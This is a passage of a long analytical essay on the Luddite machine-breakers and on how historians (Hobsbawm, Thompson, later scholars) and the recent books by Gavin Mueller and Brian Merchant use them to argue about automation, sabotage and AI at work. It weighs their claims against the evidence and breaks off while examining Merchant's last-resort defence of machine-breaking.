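# Brian Merchant and Gavin Mueller on machine-breaking as resistance to automation and AI

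## The Luddites and the historians who defended them, 1811 to 1963

The Luddites were English textile workers who, mainly between 1811 and 1817, broke machines in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. "Luddite" now means someone who dislikes new technology, and for a long time many historians saw the original Luddites in much the same way. Two British Marxist historians, Eric Hobsbawm in 1952 and E. P. Thompson in 1963, argued that the machine-breakers knew what they were doing. Gavin Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) and Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) build on that defence in their arguments about today's technology companies.

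Hobsbawm mostly explained why people attacked machines, while Thompson also sympathised with them. Neither historian urged his readers to break machines in the works that made the Luddites respectable.

### The outbreaks of 1811 to 1817

The trouble began in the villages around Nottingham, where framework knitters made stockings on frames that most of them rented from their employers, the hosiers. According to Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, the knitters were angry about the use of wide frames to make cheap material that was cut and sewn into shoddy stockings, known as "cut-ups", and about the hiring of "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. They did not object to the frame itself, which was two centuries old. Their pay was also falling. Britain was at war with Napoleon's France, and the government's restrictions on trade with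 France and its friends had closed export markets while food prices climbed.

The knitters first disabled the frames without breaking them. Early in 1811, men at the village of Arnold entered workshops and removed the jack-wires, which they left in local churches as security for the hosiers' good behaviour, as Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. The hosiers did not give way. On 11 March magistrates dispersed a crowd of knitters in Nottingham market place, and that night some of them smashed about sixty frames at Arnold. A public meeting later that month condemned the attacks but resolved to restore the old piece rates, and the district quietened for the summer.

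The attacks resumed in November because trade had worsened and there were more wide frames. This time the attackers sent hosiers threatening letters first. At Bulwell on 10 November, someone inside a hosier's house shot one of the attackers dead. The others forced their way in and destroyed the wide frames and the furniture, but left the standard frames alone. They took their name from a story about Ned Ludham, a Leicester apprentice who answered his master's reprimand by taking a hammer to a stocking frame. Horn (2005), in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, puts the Midlands damage at about 1,000 frames out of 25,000, in at least a hundred attacks.

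In the first months of 1812, machine-breaking spread north to other trades. The croppers of the West Riding of Yorkshire were highly skilled men who trimmed the nap of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. They attacked the shearing frames that mechanised this work. In Lancashire and Cheshire, cotton weavers attacked factories that housed steam-powered looms, often in crowds that had gathered to protest about food prices.

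These workers had few lawful ways to press a claim. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned collective bargaining until Parliament repealed them in 1824. Weavers could still petition, and many did, but Griffin calls the select committee Parliament appointed in 1808 a "toothless sop". The following year Parliament repealed the old rule against hiring unapprenticed men in the woollen trades.

The government responded to the machine-breaking with force. In February 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. The government sent some 12,000 troops into the disturbed counties, more than Wellington had taken to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. In Yorkshire, about 300 men wrecked Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury in April. When a band attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds a few nights later, soldiers and Cartwright's own workers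 drove it off and killed two of the attackers. The croppers then resolved to kill the owners of the large mills. Cartwright survived an attempt on his life, but Luddites fatally shot William Horsfall, who owned a mill at Marsden, on the road over Crosland Moor on 28 April 1812.

After the murder, Luddites raided for arms and drilled on the moors. George Mellor, one of Horsfall's killers, was hanged at York in January 1813, as were other Luddites. Horn counts more than thirty Luddites hanged in 1812 and 1813. Smaller waves of frame-breaking followed in 1814 and 1816, and the last ended in early 1817.

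### Hobsbawm's case: wrecking as a way to bargain

In *The machine breakers*, Hobsbawm (1952) argued against colleagues' views of Luddism. A book published two years earlier had called it a "pointless, frenzied, industrial Jacquerie" (a Jacquerie is a peasant revolt). The more considered view was that one could pity the workers who resisted mechanisation, but they were bound to fail. Hobsbawm traced these opinions to two older prejudices. Nineteenth-century defenders of free enterprise had thought that workers must learn not to resist economic truth. The Fabians, reforming socialists who wrote much of the early history of British trade unions, had thought negotiation always more effective than strong-arm methods. Both groups assumed that early workers lashed out blindly out of misery.

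He did not dispute that industrial capitalism won, but he complained that historians who began from that outcome could not see what wrecking had been for. He proposed to separate two things that the word "Luddite" lumps together.

Much wrecking was a normal means of putting pressure on an employer and implied no hostility to machines. The target could be any property he valued. Wiltshire shearmen in 1802 burned the hayricks, barns and kennels of unpopular clothiers and cut down their trees. Weavers at Melksham in 1738 cut the work in one clothier's looms because he had lowered his prices. Miners in the Northumberland coalfield burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable wage rise; in 1765 they smashed machines again and won the freedom to choose their employer when the annual contract ended. Weavers' riots in the West Country in 1726 and 1727 ended in something close to a collective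 contract, which Parliament sanctioned. Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot" and counted the Midlands Luddites of 1811 as an example.

Machine-breaking suited the way people worked. A strike is hard to organise when the workers are spread across hundreds of cottages in several counties, and harder still when the employer owns the equipment. Hobsbawm quotes a letter that the town clerk of Nottingham wrote in 1814, during a strike against a firm whose knitters mostly owned their frames. A strike could hurt such a firm. Most other firms rented frames to their knitters and so controlled them, and the clerk thought breaking the frames was perhaps the most effectual method against those firms. Wrecking also prevented strike-breaking. Badly paid workers with no strike fund are always tempted to go back, but nobody could work a pit once its winding-gear was broken.

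Other attacks did target labour-saving machines, but Hobsbawm argued that this hostility was more selective than legend had it. Workers judged each machine by its effect on their employment and customary standard of life, in which he included freedom and dignity. The Lancashire crowds of 1778 to 1780 spared spinning-jennies with twenty-four spindles or fewer, which a family could use at home, and destroyed the larger ones that only a factory could use. Printers put up little resistance to the power-press, which did not threaten them. Many small masters also disliked machinery, fearing that it would let their biggest rivals take over the trade, and during the farm labourers' revolt of 1830 some farmers put their threshing machines out for the crowd to break. Hobsbawm argued that the innovating employers prevailed through the support of the state rather than public opinion.

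Hobsbawm judged wrecking "at least as effective as any other means of bringing trade union pressure" for groups such as weavers, seamen and miners before national unions existed, though he added that this was not claiming much. These workers were nearly always on the defensive, so success meant holding wages steady. The threat of wrecking mattered as much as the wrecking itself. In 1829 a leading colliery manager was asked whether owners could cut wages in the Tyne and Wear coalfield without risking the destruction of the mines, and he thought they could not.

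Hobsbawm's phrase "collective bargaining by riot" fits an attack only under certain conditions. The attackers need someone to bargain with, and the knitters knew whose frames they were breaking and that the same man set their pay. They also need a demand he can grant and a way to call off the attack once he does. The jack-wires in the churches are the clearest example, since the knitters offered to return them in exchange for fair prices and apprenticed labour. The targets have to follow from the demand, as they did at Bulwell, because an employer who expects to lose his property whatever he concedes has no reason to concede. Finally, the neighbours have to keep quiet. Hobsbawm noted that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a Luddite, though plenty of small masters must have known who had broken their frames. If any of these conditions is missing, the attack may still be understandable, but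 Hobsbawm's argument no longer explains why it should work.

The phrase also leaves out the threat to people. In a passage that Hobsbawm quotes, employers hesitated to provoke their men for fear that a master's "property and perhaps his life" would be in danger. Workers usually damaged only property, but part of the force of their attacks came from the possibility that they would hurt someone.

### Thompson's case: broken custom and the edge of insurrection

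In *The Making of the English Working Class*, Thompson (1963) set out to rescue the stockinger, the Luddite cropper and the hand-loom weaver from "the enormous condescension of posterity", by which he meant the habit of judging people by whether later events proved them right. He conceded that their trades may have been dying, their hostility to industry backward-looking and their conspiracies foolhardy. But they had lived through the upheaval and later critics had not, and their aspirations "were valid in terms of their own experience". He also gave later writers grounds to look to the Luddites for more than history, by suggesting that lost causes might yield insight into "social evils which we have yet to cure" and that some might still be won in the industrialising countries of Asia and Africa.

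Thompson makes his argument about the Luddites themselves in a chapter called "An Army of Redressers", which a French publisher has issued separately as *Une armée de justiciers* (1963). He thought hunger and bad trade helped explain when Luddism broke out, but not the form it took, which he traced to the law. English workers had inherited statutes, some of them Tudor, that regulated apprenticeship and allowed magistrates to fix wages. The statutes had often worked against them, and magistrates seldom enforced the parts that did not. Still, they supported a belief that a trade existed to provide a living for the people in it, and that an employer who undercut his neighbours with shoddy goods and untrained labour was doing something wrong and probably illegal.

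Parliament removed nearly all of this within about ten years. It suspended the woollen regulations in 1803 and repealed them in 1809, and in 1813 and 1814 it abolished the apprenticeship rules and the power to fix wages. Workers who faced punishment under the Combination Acts for acting as a union asked the courts and Parliament to enforce the laws that remained. They lost most of their lawsuits, and the few they won used up their funds. In 1811 weavers asking for a minimum wage collected 40,000 signatures in Manchester, 30,000 in Scotland and 7,000 in Bolton, but got nothing. Thompson wrote that Luddism came at the "crisis point in the abrogation of paternalist legislation".

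His best illustration of the bind comes from Glasgow. The weavers there stayed within the law, took legal advice at every step and won their wage case in the higher courts, but the manufacturers refused to pay. When the weavers held an orderly strike from Aberdeen to Carlisle in the last weeks of 1812, the authorities arrested their leaders and imprisoned them for four to eighteen months. These events came too late to have caused Luddism, since the worst of the machine-breaking was over by then, but they do show what patience would probably have brought the English weavers. They are therefore strong evidence for what might be called the last-resort argument, the claim that breaking machines was justified, or at least understandable, because petitions, law and negotiation had failed.

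Thompson also denied that the Luddites wanted only to return to the past. At various times they asked for a legal minimum wage, arbitration, limits on the exploitation of women and children, work for skilled men displaced by machines, and the right to organise. He thought they predicted the short-term effects better than the people who lectured them did. Between 1806 and 1817 the number of shearing frames in Yorkshire rose from about 100 to 1,462, and cropping disappeared as a skilled trade.

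Thompson disagreed with Hobsbawm about the politics of Luddism. He agreed that wrecking had long served as a bargaining tool, and he gave evidence of discipline in the Midlands. In one Derbyshire village, two men calling themselves inspectors toured the knitters, read out a list of acceptable prices and left notes on certain frames telling other Luddites not to touch them. But he thought the movement as a whole was "quasi-insurrectionary", always close to wider revolutionary aims even though it was never a conscious revolution. Luddism stayed closest to an industrial dispute in Nottinghamshire and was more political and more confused in Lancashire. In Yorkshire it began with shearing frames and moved on to arms and oaths. Hobsbawm's model does not account for that last development, because drilling on a moor at night was not a way to negotiate piece rates, and the murder of Horsfall removed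 the one person who could have conceded anything at his mill.

### What later research has changed

Both accounts treat Luddism as a stage on the way to the modern labour movement, the claim that later historians have been least willing to accept. Navickas, in *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812*, denies that it was about the development of working-class consciousness and finds instead various local grievances that shared a name. Binfield still regards it as an important step towards class consciousness and trade unions. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "class". Thompson thought of class as something that happens when people come to feel that they share interests against others, rather than as a fixed group with a programme. On that definition, his view is supported by the miners who joined the attacks on cotton mills though they had no looms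 of their own to lose. Griffin reads the same solidarity as a community defending itself, which fits the evidence equally well.

Luddism also had no central command. A spy obtained a letter from a "secretary to General Ludd" at Nottingham to a junior Ludd at Huddersfield, which suggests some contact between the regions, but Griffin describes the protests as otherwise linked only by an idea. Fear among the Luddites' opponents also helped to connect the protests. Navickas uses the diary of Matthew Tomlinson, a tenant farmer near Wakefield, whose neighbours dismantled their own threshing machines in April 1812 because of a rumour. Tomlinson thought them foolish, kept his machine running and sat up with a loaded gun beside his corn stacks. Nobody came, though a few miles away someone did burn a barn with a threshing machine inside it. Horn reports a consensus that Britain was too well governed,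 or too heavily policed, for a revolution to have broken out. If so, the insurrection Thompson described was more an aim of some Luddites than a real prospect.

This research weakens the argument that machine-breaking was a last resort. Navickas writes that it was "not a spontaneous tactic of last resort"; workers used it alongside strikes and negotiation. Hobsbawm's own examples support her, since most of them predate the Combination Acts by decades. Griffin points out that the Wiltshire shearmen of 1802 had an organisation and still wrecked mills, which counts against Hobsbawm's view that wrecking belonged to trades where unions hardly existed. Matthew Roberts, whose research Griffin summarises, finds that in the Nottinghamshire villages, unlike in the town, neither unions nor appeals to the law were central. Many of the men who broke frames there had probably not exhausted the peaceful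 options first. It is still true, and important, that Parliament had closed off the lawful remedies for the trades as a whole, but this does not show that each band of frame-breakers had tried them.

Hobsbawm's distinction between pressuring employers and opposing machines has also become less clear. He wrote that the great Midlands attacks were not directed against new machinery at all. But the men at Bulwell singled out the wide frames, which belonged to the hosier and were also what they objected to.

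On results, historians agree more than one might expect. Horn's survey finds limited and mostly temporary successes, and the regional picture, with details from Hobsbawm, Thompson and Griffin, looks like this:

| Place and date | Main target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| West Country, 1799–1802 | Gig mills (which raised the nap on cloth) and shearing frames | Gig mills did not return until after 1815 |
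| East Midlands, 1811–12 | Hosiers' frames, above all wide ones | Higher wages and a halt to cut-ups, both short-lived |
| West Riding, 1812 | Shearing frames | A brief halt to their use, then rapid spread |
| Lancashire and Cheshire, 1812 | Steam-loom factories | No lasting check on the factory system |
| Southern England, 1830 | Threshing machines | Far fewer machines for at least a generation; wage gains soon lost |

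*Captain Swing* (Randall, 2009) looks back at Hobsbawm and George Rudé's 1969 book of the same title, a study of the farm labourers' revolt of 1830. Hobsbawm and Rudé concluded that these labourers, though unorganised and apparently helpless, had achieved more than the Luddites or any other machine-breakers of the century. Nineteen people were executed and 481 were transported to Australia for their part in the revolt. Hobsbawm admitted that he could not tell how much of the machine-breakers' success was due to the men themselves and how much to employers who had never much wanted the machines. The West Country's resistance succeeded, but the region was already losing its trade to the mills of Yorkshire.

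Horn's comparison with France suggests that machine-breaking worked better where manufacturers could not count on the state to protect them. French workers wrecked machines during the revolution in 1789, and the fear of more wrecking discouraged manufacturers from mechanising. English manufacturers expected the state to protect them, and on the whole it did. After Lancashire crowds wrecked his machines in 1767 and 1769, James Hargreaves, the inventor of the spinning-jenny, moved to Nottinghamshire, a county already notorious for machine-breaking. Horn offers this explanation as provisional, but it fits the table, in which wrecking was most successful where employers were half-hearted about their machines and least successful where they were committed to them and had soldiers at hand.

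The word "Luddite" had lost its connection to wages and apprentices and come to mean any opponent of new technology, as *Understanding Crowd Action* notes. Kirkpatrick Sale's *Rebels against the Future* (1995) recast the movement itself, in Binfield's summary, as a general resistance to technology. "Neo-Luddite" therefore came to cover both people who reject technology as such and labour-minded writers, including Mueller and Merchant, who ask who controls it and who is harmed by it. Others would reclaim the Luddites' values without the violence, as in Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*.

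## Mueller's case for sabotage in Breaking Things at Work, 2021

Hobsbawm and Thompson defended machine-breakers from more than a century earlier. Gavin Mueller, who teaches media studies at the University of Amsterdam and helps edit the Marxist magazine *Viewpoint*, thinks that workers today already do much of what the Luddites did, and that the left should back them. In *Breaking Things at Work* (2021), he argues that employers adopt new technology largely to speed up, divide and control their workers, and that workers have therefore often fought the machines themselves. Since Marxists claim to take the workers' side, he thinks they should support this resistance. He writes that "to be a good Marxist is to also be a Luddite", a line Loeb quotes in *Specters of Ludd*, a long review of the book.

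Most Marxists have disagreed. Mueller began his research when "accelerationism" was fashionable on the left, according to Santiago's account of one of his talks. Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* and Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams's *Inventing the Future* argued that automation could free people from work if the public, rather than a few billionaires, controlled it. Mueller traces the idea back to Lenin and to Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of German socialism before the First World War. Lenin admired the "scientific management" of the American engineer Frederick Taylor, who had managers split a job into small timed operations and dictate how to do each one. Lenin thought this could shorten the working day under socialism, but it helped Soviet managers suppress resistance on the shop floor, according to *Emergency Breaks*, the historian Erik Baker's review in Real Life.

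In *Fully Decelerated Carbon-Neutral Luddism*, Muldoon (2021) complains that Mueller caricatures his opponents. Kautsky wanted workers to govern their own factories and warned that a communist economy without workplace democracy could become "a basis for despotism". Srnicek and Williams also reject Taylor's methods, and claim only that most other technologies can serve more than one purpose. Muldoon is right, because the Soviet record is good evidence against Lenin but not against people who had asked for something different.

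### How machines control workers

In an interview with Notes from Below, a journal of workers' inquiry, Mueller gives the example of a manager who notices that workers stop to talk or smoke as they walk between stations. An assembly line ends this by keeping each worker in one place at one repetitive task. An app that sends instructions to each courier separately has much the same effect, since the couriers have no reason to meet. Taylor's system also moved knowledge of the job from workers to managers, who could then replace anyone who objected. On this view, the machine is already political before workers resist it.

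Mueller does not extend this to every invention. "I like vaccines, OK?" he told the presenter of On the Media's *Lessons from the Luddites*, a public radio programme. Muldoon thinks the book uses the word "technology" loosely, to mean a device, a factory or a regime of discipline, and that Mueller's real target is systems for managing labour. The argument is more convincing when read that way, because it is easier to show that an employer uses a wristband to drive workers harder than to show that wristbands are bad.

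### From the Luddites to the dockers

Mueller largely accepts Hobsbawm's account of the Luddites, in which wrecking both put pressure on employers and held the workers together, but he makes the second effect the main one. He draws on "class composition", an idea Italian Marxists developed to describe how workers become a class by fighting side by side rather than by having similar jobs. He also presents machine-breaking as one method among several, which the Luddites kept for the most stubborn owners. In an 1812 letter from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest", they threatened the frames of employers who did not pay in coin and promised to protect the frames of those who complied.

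Wages around Nottingham rose for a time before troops and hangings ended the Luddite movement. Mueller argues that eventual success is "a poor criterion" for judging an action before or while it happens. This is a fair defence of the Luddites, who could not have known the outcome, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to copy them, who needs some idea of whether sabotage is likely to work. On the radio, Mueller cited the French machine-breakers as a success, saying that factories there stayed closed for twenty years. This is a much stronger claim than Horn's, which only provisionally links machine-breaking to slow mechanisation.

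A century later the Industrial Workers of the World (IWW), a militant American union of mostly transient workers, developed a theory of sabotage. Mueller's *Epidemic of Sabotage* (2021), an extract from the book, describes two pamphlets that the union published in 1913. Walker C. Smith used the word for almost anything that interfered with an employer's profits, from disabling a machine to staying away from work or following the rules to the letter. He even included making goods better than the employer wanted, as when workers refused to adulterate food. Smith expected sabotage to cost employers money, but he valued it more for the courage and initiative it would give workers who were still too weak to fight their employers openly.

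Elizabeth Gurley Flynn, who wrote the other pamphlet, defined sabotage as "the deliberate withdrawal of efficiency by a competent worker". She thought workers already practised it without a name for it. During the 1913 silk strike at Paterson, New Jersey, one worker said that when the bosses refused him a half day off, he slipped the belt off his machine and took the time off anyway. Flynn wanted organisers to study such acts before judging them, and Mueller follows her method throughout.

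The broad definition matters for understanding Mueller because much of the sabotage he admires damages no property. The silk worker got his half day, but the pamphlets hurt the IWW. After prosecutors used one against an organiser, the union withdrew both and publicly renounced sabotage. The clearest victory over Taylor's system in these years came from a strike at the Watertown Arsenal, a government weapons factory. Loeb notes that Congress sided with the workers.

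After the Second World War, American union leaders mostly left the organisation of production to managers and bargained for higher pay and pensions. Workers who disliked the new machines often had to act without those leaders. In 1949 and 1950, coal miners held a series of bitter strikes against continuous mining machines. Pirani (2021) describes Mueller's interest in how a small circle of radicals around the newspaper *News and Letters* interpreted these strikes. One of them, the Detroit car worker Charles Denby, asked why anyone assumed that people in a new society would want to work with automation, even if they controlled it. On the docks, where shipping containers were replacing older ways of loading, workers used sabotage and go-slows as well as strikes.

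The workers who resisted automation lost. The number of American coal miners fell from 415,000 in 1950 to 180,000 in 1960, while output per miner doubled, according to Zerowork, a 1970s Marxist journal that Mueller quotes on the meaning of class. The miners who kept their jobs earned considerably more. On the west coast, the leaders of the dockers' union accepted mechanisation in 1961, and containers soon transformed the ports. Mueller blames union leaders for giving up control of the work, and he may be right. These cases show that opposition to automation was common among the people it affected, whatever their leaders thought, but they cannot show that more sabotage would have saved the jobs.

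### Hackers, pirates and free software

The Luddites in Mueller's last group of cases are computer programmers. Early hobbyists learned to program by borrowing and altering one another's code. When companies began to sell software under copyright, that sharing became illegal. Richard Stallman and his allies responded with licences that let anyone use, change and pass on a program, provided they passed on their own version under the same terms. People could therefore use each free program to make more free programs. The best-known result is the operating system Linux.

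Mueller thinks shared languages and open code preserved programming as a craft, because people could learn outside the company and take their skills with them. If Microsoft and Apple had each trained programmers in a private language, he argues, a programmer who left one company would have had to start again. This is the most lasting success among his examples, but the programmers achieved it by writing licences and building an alternative, and did not have to break anything.

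He also includes farmers who installed pirated software on John Deere tractors. The company had locked the machines so that only a licensed technician could finish a repair, at $230 plus $130 an hour. The farmers got their tractors working, and some members of Congress took an interest in regulating the industry. Shoppers on Reddit swapped tips for cheating self-checkout machines and got cheaper groceries. They reasoned that a shop owed them something for making them do a cashier's job.

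Loeb doubts that all of this is Luddism. He expects many hackers to dislike the name and many self-described Luddites to scoff at the idea that buying drugs with bitcoin on the dark web belongs to their tradition. Mueller's best answer is that the Luddites were also skilled users of machines who wanted tools they controlled, and that he is describing a shared attitude rather than a movement with members. This answer works well for the free-software programmers, who were defending a trade, but much less well for the shoppers, who made no demand that the shop could meet. A supermarket that loses a few steaks can't tell that its customers want the cashiers back. Mueller may find Luddism so widely because his definition covers every unauthorised use of a machine.

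The book came out in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, and Mueller was not writing about generative AI. His last chapter treats AI mainly as a way of managing people and as something that depends on them. Mirzai, another reviewer, praises his account of the hidden human labour behind the machine-learning systems that run digital platforms. Mueller also discusses an Amazon worker who lost her job after falling behind the pace set by an algorithm; her managers told her that the machine had fired her. He welcomes Google employees' protests against developing AI to help the Pentagon choose targets. These examples fit his argument about control, but they do not settle what workers should do about a system that can replace most of their work, a prospect he thought the accelerationists had oversold.

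Current Affairs' *The Luddites Were Right*, an enthusiastic review of the book, opens with hospital workers who in 2013 beat delivery robots with baseball bats and stabbed them in their "faces". The story seems not to come from Mueller. The reviewer does not credit it to him, and the details match MIT Technology Review's *Robo-Sabotage Is Surprisingly Common* (2015), in which the researcher Matt Beane described his own study of three hospitals. In Beane's less dramatic version, workers did the stabbing with pens, and much of the sabotage consisted of hiding the robots, walking slowly in front of them or not using them. The hospitals had not replaced delivery staff who quit. Beane understood the anger but called the resistance "misdirected", because he thought computers and software had eliminated far more jobs than robots had.

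### What Mueller recommends

In the introduction, Mueller writes that he wants to show that workers have repeatedly become Luddites on their own, not just to urge movements to smash machinery. He recommends a "decelerationist" politics, which *Decelerate Now* (2020), an essay he adapted from the book, defines as slowing down change, undermining technological "progress" and limiting the greed of capital while workers organise. He argues that workers can hardly build an organisation if their employer keeps rearranging the work.

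Many of the measures Mueller mentions are ordinary, such as a tax on robots, smaller tax breaks for automation, a French law that protects bookshops from Amazon's free shipping, and the campaign for a right to repair one's equipment. He cites a poll in which 85 per cent of Americans favoured restricting automation to the most dangerous jobs. He does not expect reforms to be enough, because he thinks only struggle can end capitalism. He hopes scattered grievances will join up, as he believes they do in successful revolutions, once people recognise their own resistance and other people's, "perhaps especially, when it involves breaking things at work".

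Reviewers have interpreted Mueller's case differently. The Battleground's *Rage Against the Machines* (2021) describes it as a proposal for greater public control over how new technology comes into use. The Current Affairs reviewer thinks Mueller has shown that smashing must be part of any successful resistance. The text supports a position between these two. Mueller explains sabotage, plainly sympathises with it and wants the left to welcome it, but he does not tell anyone to break a particular machine or say when it would be justified. He came closer in a 2023 review of Merchant's book, where he wrote that a break with the future Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk have planned "might require a few hammers" (quoted in HOLO's *What Tech Workers Can Learn from Luddite Histories*, 2023).

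Muldoon's most practical objection is that Mueller offers no way to tell harmful technologies from useful ones. Mueller's reply, in the radio interview, is to ask the people who have to work with them, which is a reasonable place to start. But as Muldoon points out, Kautsky had already recognized that workers who control an industry may cut their hours and raise their prices without regard for everyone else. Mueller says little about who should decide when a technology is bad for the people who operate it but good for the people who depend on it.

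### Whether sabotage builds anything

Mueller's case depends heavily on the claim that breaking things brings workers together. He told Notes from Below that people feel most solidarity with their co-workers when they are all doing something they are not supposed to, such as abusing the copying machine, because they find out whom they can trust. The Luddites are his best evidence, since whole communities refused to inform on them.

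In his review, Baker gives reasons to doubt how far this goes. He agrees that small acts of sabotage in Amazon's warehouses have grown into more organised militancy, but notes that the 2021 union drive at Bessemer, Alabama, failed. Tesla had at least two well-known cases of sabotage in a few years, and Musk still kept the unions out. Baker also asks what "breaking things at work" could mean to someone who works several fast-food jobs or lives on disability insurance. When he wrote, the struggles bringing people together were mostly about healthcare, housing and the police. Mueller could answer that he never confined politics to the shop floor. When Holmes (2021) asked him a similar question, he said that resistance always exists but is often unconnected, so he wants to start from it.

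That is a fair description of the problem, but sabotage seems an awkward way to solve it. People who damage equipment usually have to keep quiet about it, which makes it hard to recruit strangers or negotiate in public. The villages that protected the Luddites were close communities before anyone broke a frame. The Notes from Below interviewer offered a more encouraging case, in which university cleaners in Britain refused to clock in with a thumb scanner and their union made the employer remove it. Mueller called it a "beautiful example", and it is, but the cleaners won by refusing openly with a union behind them, and they didn't damage the scanner.

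Martin (2021), a scholar of nonviolent action, reviewed the book for the *Journal of Resistance Studies* and liked much of it. He thought that anyone who believed sabotage at work was rare or backward-looking would have to reconsider. He also compared free software to Gandhi's "constructive programme" of building alternatives to an unjust system. But he regretted that the book did not mention the social movements that have opposed particular technologies. He judged the campaign against nuclear power very successful, though it did not rely on sabotage and involved few workers in the industry. The campaign trained people in nonviolent action and made decisions by consensus, while many Western Marxists at first supported nuclear power.

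Mueller's best reply would be that he was writing about work, where employees have a power over production that outside protesters lack. He also hopes for an alliance with environmentalists. But Martin's example still counts against him, because it shows people forming a movement against a technology, and often winning, without the sabotage through which Mueller thinks people learn solidarity. Martin does not rule sabotage out, and says movements could plan for it if it can play a significant role. But he thinks Mueller, who wants to turn critics of technology into Marxists, still has to show what Marxism can offer the many movements that already oppose particular technologies.

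## Merchant's account of the Luddites in Blood in the Machine, 2023

Brian Merchant came to the Luddites through technology journalism rather than Marxism. He had written a history of the iPhone and was the *Los Angeles Times*'s technology columnist when *Blood in the Machine* came out in September 2023. He told Truthout, a left-wing news site, that as a reporter he had often heard technology executives and publicists call Uber's critics Luddites. Then he came across an academic study of the movement and concluded that they had misunderstood it. His book retells the uprising for general readers and argues that technology companies now treat workers much as the mill owners did.

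### A history told through people

Most of the book is narrative, in short chapters that each follow one person. The central figure is George Mellor, the Huddersfield cropper who led the local Luddites. George Yatchisin, in the California Review of Books, calls him the book's tragic hero. Merchant contrasts the weavers' hunger with the Prince Regent's parties, and follows Lord Byron speaking in Parliament against hanging machine-breakers. Yatchisin found the chapters on Robert Blincoe the most powerful. Blincoe, an orphan, went to work in a cotton mill at seven and spent a decade at forced labour, which mangled his hands. A journalist wrote down his story, which probably inspired *Oliver Twist* and helped push factory reforms through Parliament. His childhood supports Merchant's argument by showing what the Luddites feared.

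The Luddites left few records of their own because Parliament had made frame-breaking a hanging offence. Merchant therefore relies partly on oral histories and sometimes on imagination, which makes the book a better guide to what the Luddites did than to what Mellor was thinking. In Cleveland Review of Books' *A Real and Un-Automated Horse*, the novelist Patrick McGinty gives the example of the Great Comet of 1811. Merchant knows that it passed over Mellor's town, so he imagines what Mellor would have made of it. Mellor's most striking line is about a conspiracy to "improve and improve" until the working man is "improved off the face of creation". Historians only imagine that he said it, as Merchant notes in *A new tech rebellion is taking shape*, an excerpt from the book.

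One conversation in the book anticipates Mueller's disagreement with the accelerationists. John Booth, a saddle-maker's apprentice and a friend of Mellor's, suggests that machinery might be a blessing "if society was differently constituted". Mellor answers that such sermons are no use to starving men. In *Justice, death or revenge*, Floreani (2023) applies Mellor's answer to Amazon and Uber, and asks what evidence there is that their automation will give workers more leisure or dignity.

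### From mill owners to "tech titans"

Merchant calls the factory owners "entrepreneurs", "the one percent" and "tech titans", and compares the Luddites to Occupy Wall Street. He ends the book with reporting on Amazon's warehouses and on gig workers, whose apps he describes as a "psychic factory". Mueller, who reviewed the book in *The Luddites of Big Tech* (The New York Times, 2023), thought Mellor's nearest modern counterpart was Chris Smalls, who led the first successful union drive at an Amazon warehouse in 2022. Both men struggled to advance at work. Mellor had trained for seven years in a trade that machines were taking over, and Amazon turned Smalls down for promotion dozens of times in five years. Unlike Mellor, Smalls could respond by organising a legal union.

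The comparison works best for how owners introduce technology. In the 1800s a factory boss might argue that his mill was exempt from the apprenticeship laws. Merchant (2023) writes in *Why we should all be Luddites* that a ride-hailing company now claims to be a software firm to avoid the rules for taxis. In both periods, owners also used machines to pay less for skilled work without getting rid of the worker. The Hollywood screenwriters who struck in 2023 expected studios to have AI produce a poor script and then pay a writer a reduced fee to fix it. Merchant also gives an example of a machine that textile workers wanted. According to Kirkus Reviews, they asked for a device to count the threads in cloth, which would have proved its quality, and the owners refused.

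Merchant went further in *What the Luddites Can Teach Us about AI*, telling Scientific American that the parallels with generative AI are "uncanny" and in many cases one to one. That is too strong. The Luddites could neither vote nor legally form a union. Mellor could see William Horsfall's mill on the edge of town, whereas Merchant concedes that a machine is harder to smash when it is far away or consists of code. The comparison with shoddy stockings also depends on the machine doing worse work than the person. Where AI does the job equally well, an employer needs the workers less, and a strike costs the company less.

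Kyle Chayka, in a New Yorker review that appears on Portside as *Rethinking the Luddites in the Age of A.I*, admired the book's storytelling but thought its analysis was weaker. Robert Bellafiore made a similar complaint in the Washington Free Beacon's *Learning From the Luddites*. He found the story breathless and thought Merchant jumped from minor characters to sweeping claims about capitalism.

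### Machine-breaking as a last resort

Merchant's defence of the Luddites runs through the whole story. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. The owners were using certain machines in ways that hurt whole communities.
2. The workers had tried the lawful ways of stopping this, and Parliament and the employers had closed them off.
3. The attackers chose their targets, warned the owners and broke only the machines that did the harm.
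4. The attacks won concessions that petitions had not.
5. The Luddites were therefore justified in breaking the machines.

For the claim about harm, Merchant relies on a phrase from an 1812 letter in which the Luddites opposed "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality". He also notes that a Lancashire weaver's weekly wage fell from 25 shillings in 1800 to 14 in 1811. But in *Blood in the Machine*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible, he said that few power looms were running when the weavers grew angry, and that the prospect of more was what alarmed them. Machines can therefore hardly have caused most of the fall in wages. The claim is stronger for the croppers and stocking knitters, because machines had already reached their trades.

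Merchant's account of the lawful routes is much like Thompson's. He adds that there were proposals to tax machine-made cloth to support workers, and that employers refused to introduce the machines gradually. Navickas's objection that workers used wrecking alongside peaceful methods, rather than after them, applies here too, and Merchant's own account of the framework knitter Gravener Henson supports it. Henson lobbied Parliament for his trade and, Merchant thinks, was probably smashing machines when he was not in London.

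The evidence for careful targeting is better. In a typical letter, the Luddites told an owner how many "obnoxious machines" he had, how many people the machines had put out of work and when he must take them down. Many owners complied. If one did not, the raiders broke those machines and left the rest. Merchant fittingly describes this with Hobsbawm's phrase "collective bargaining by riot". He also briefly mentions that raiders sometimes held an overseer at gunpoint, so even a disciplined raid could threaten people.

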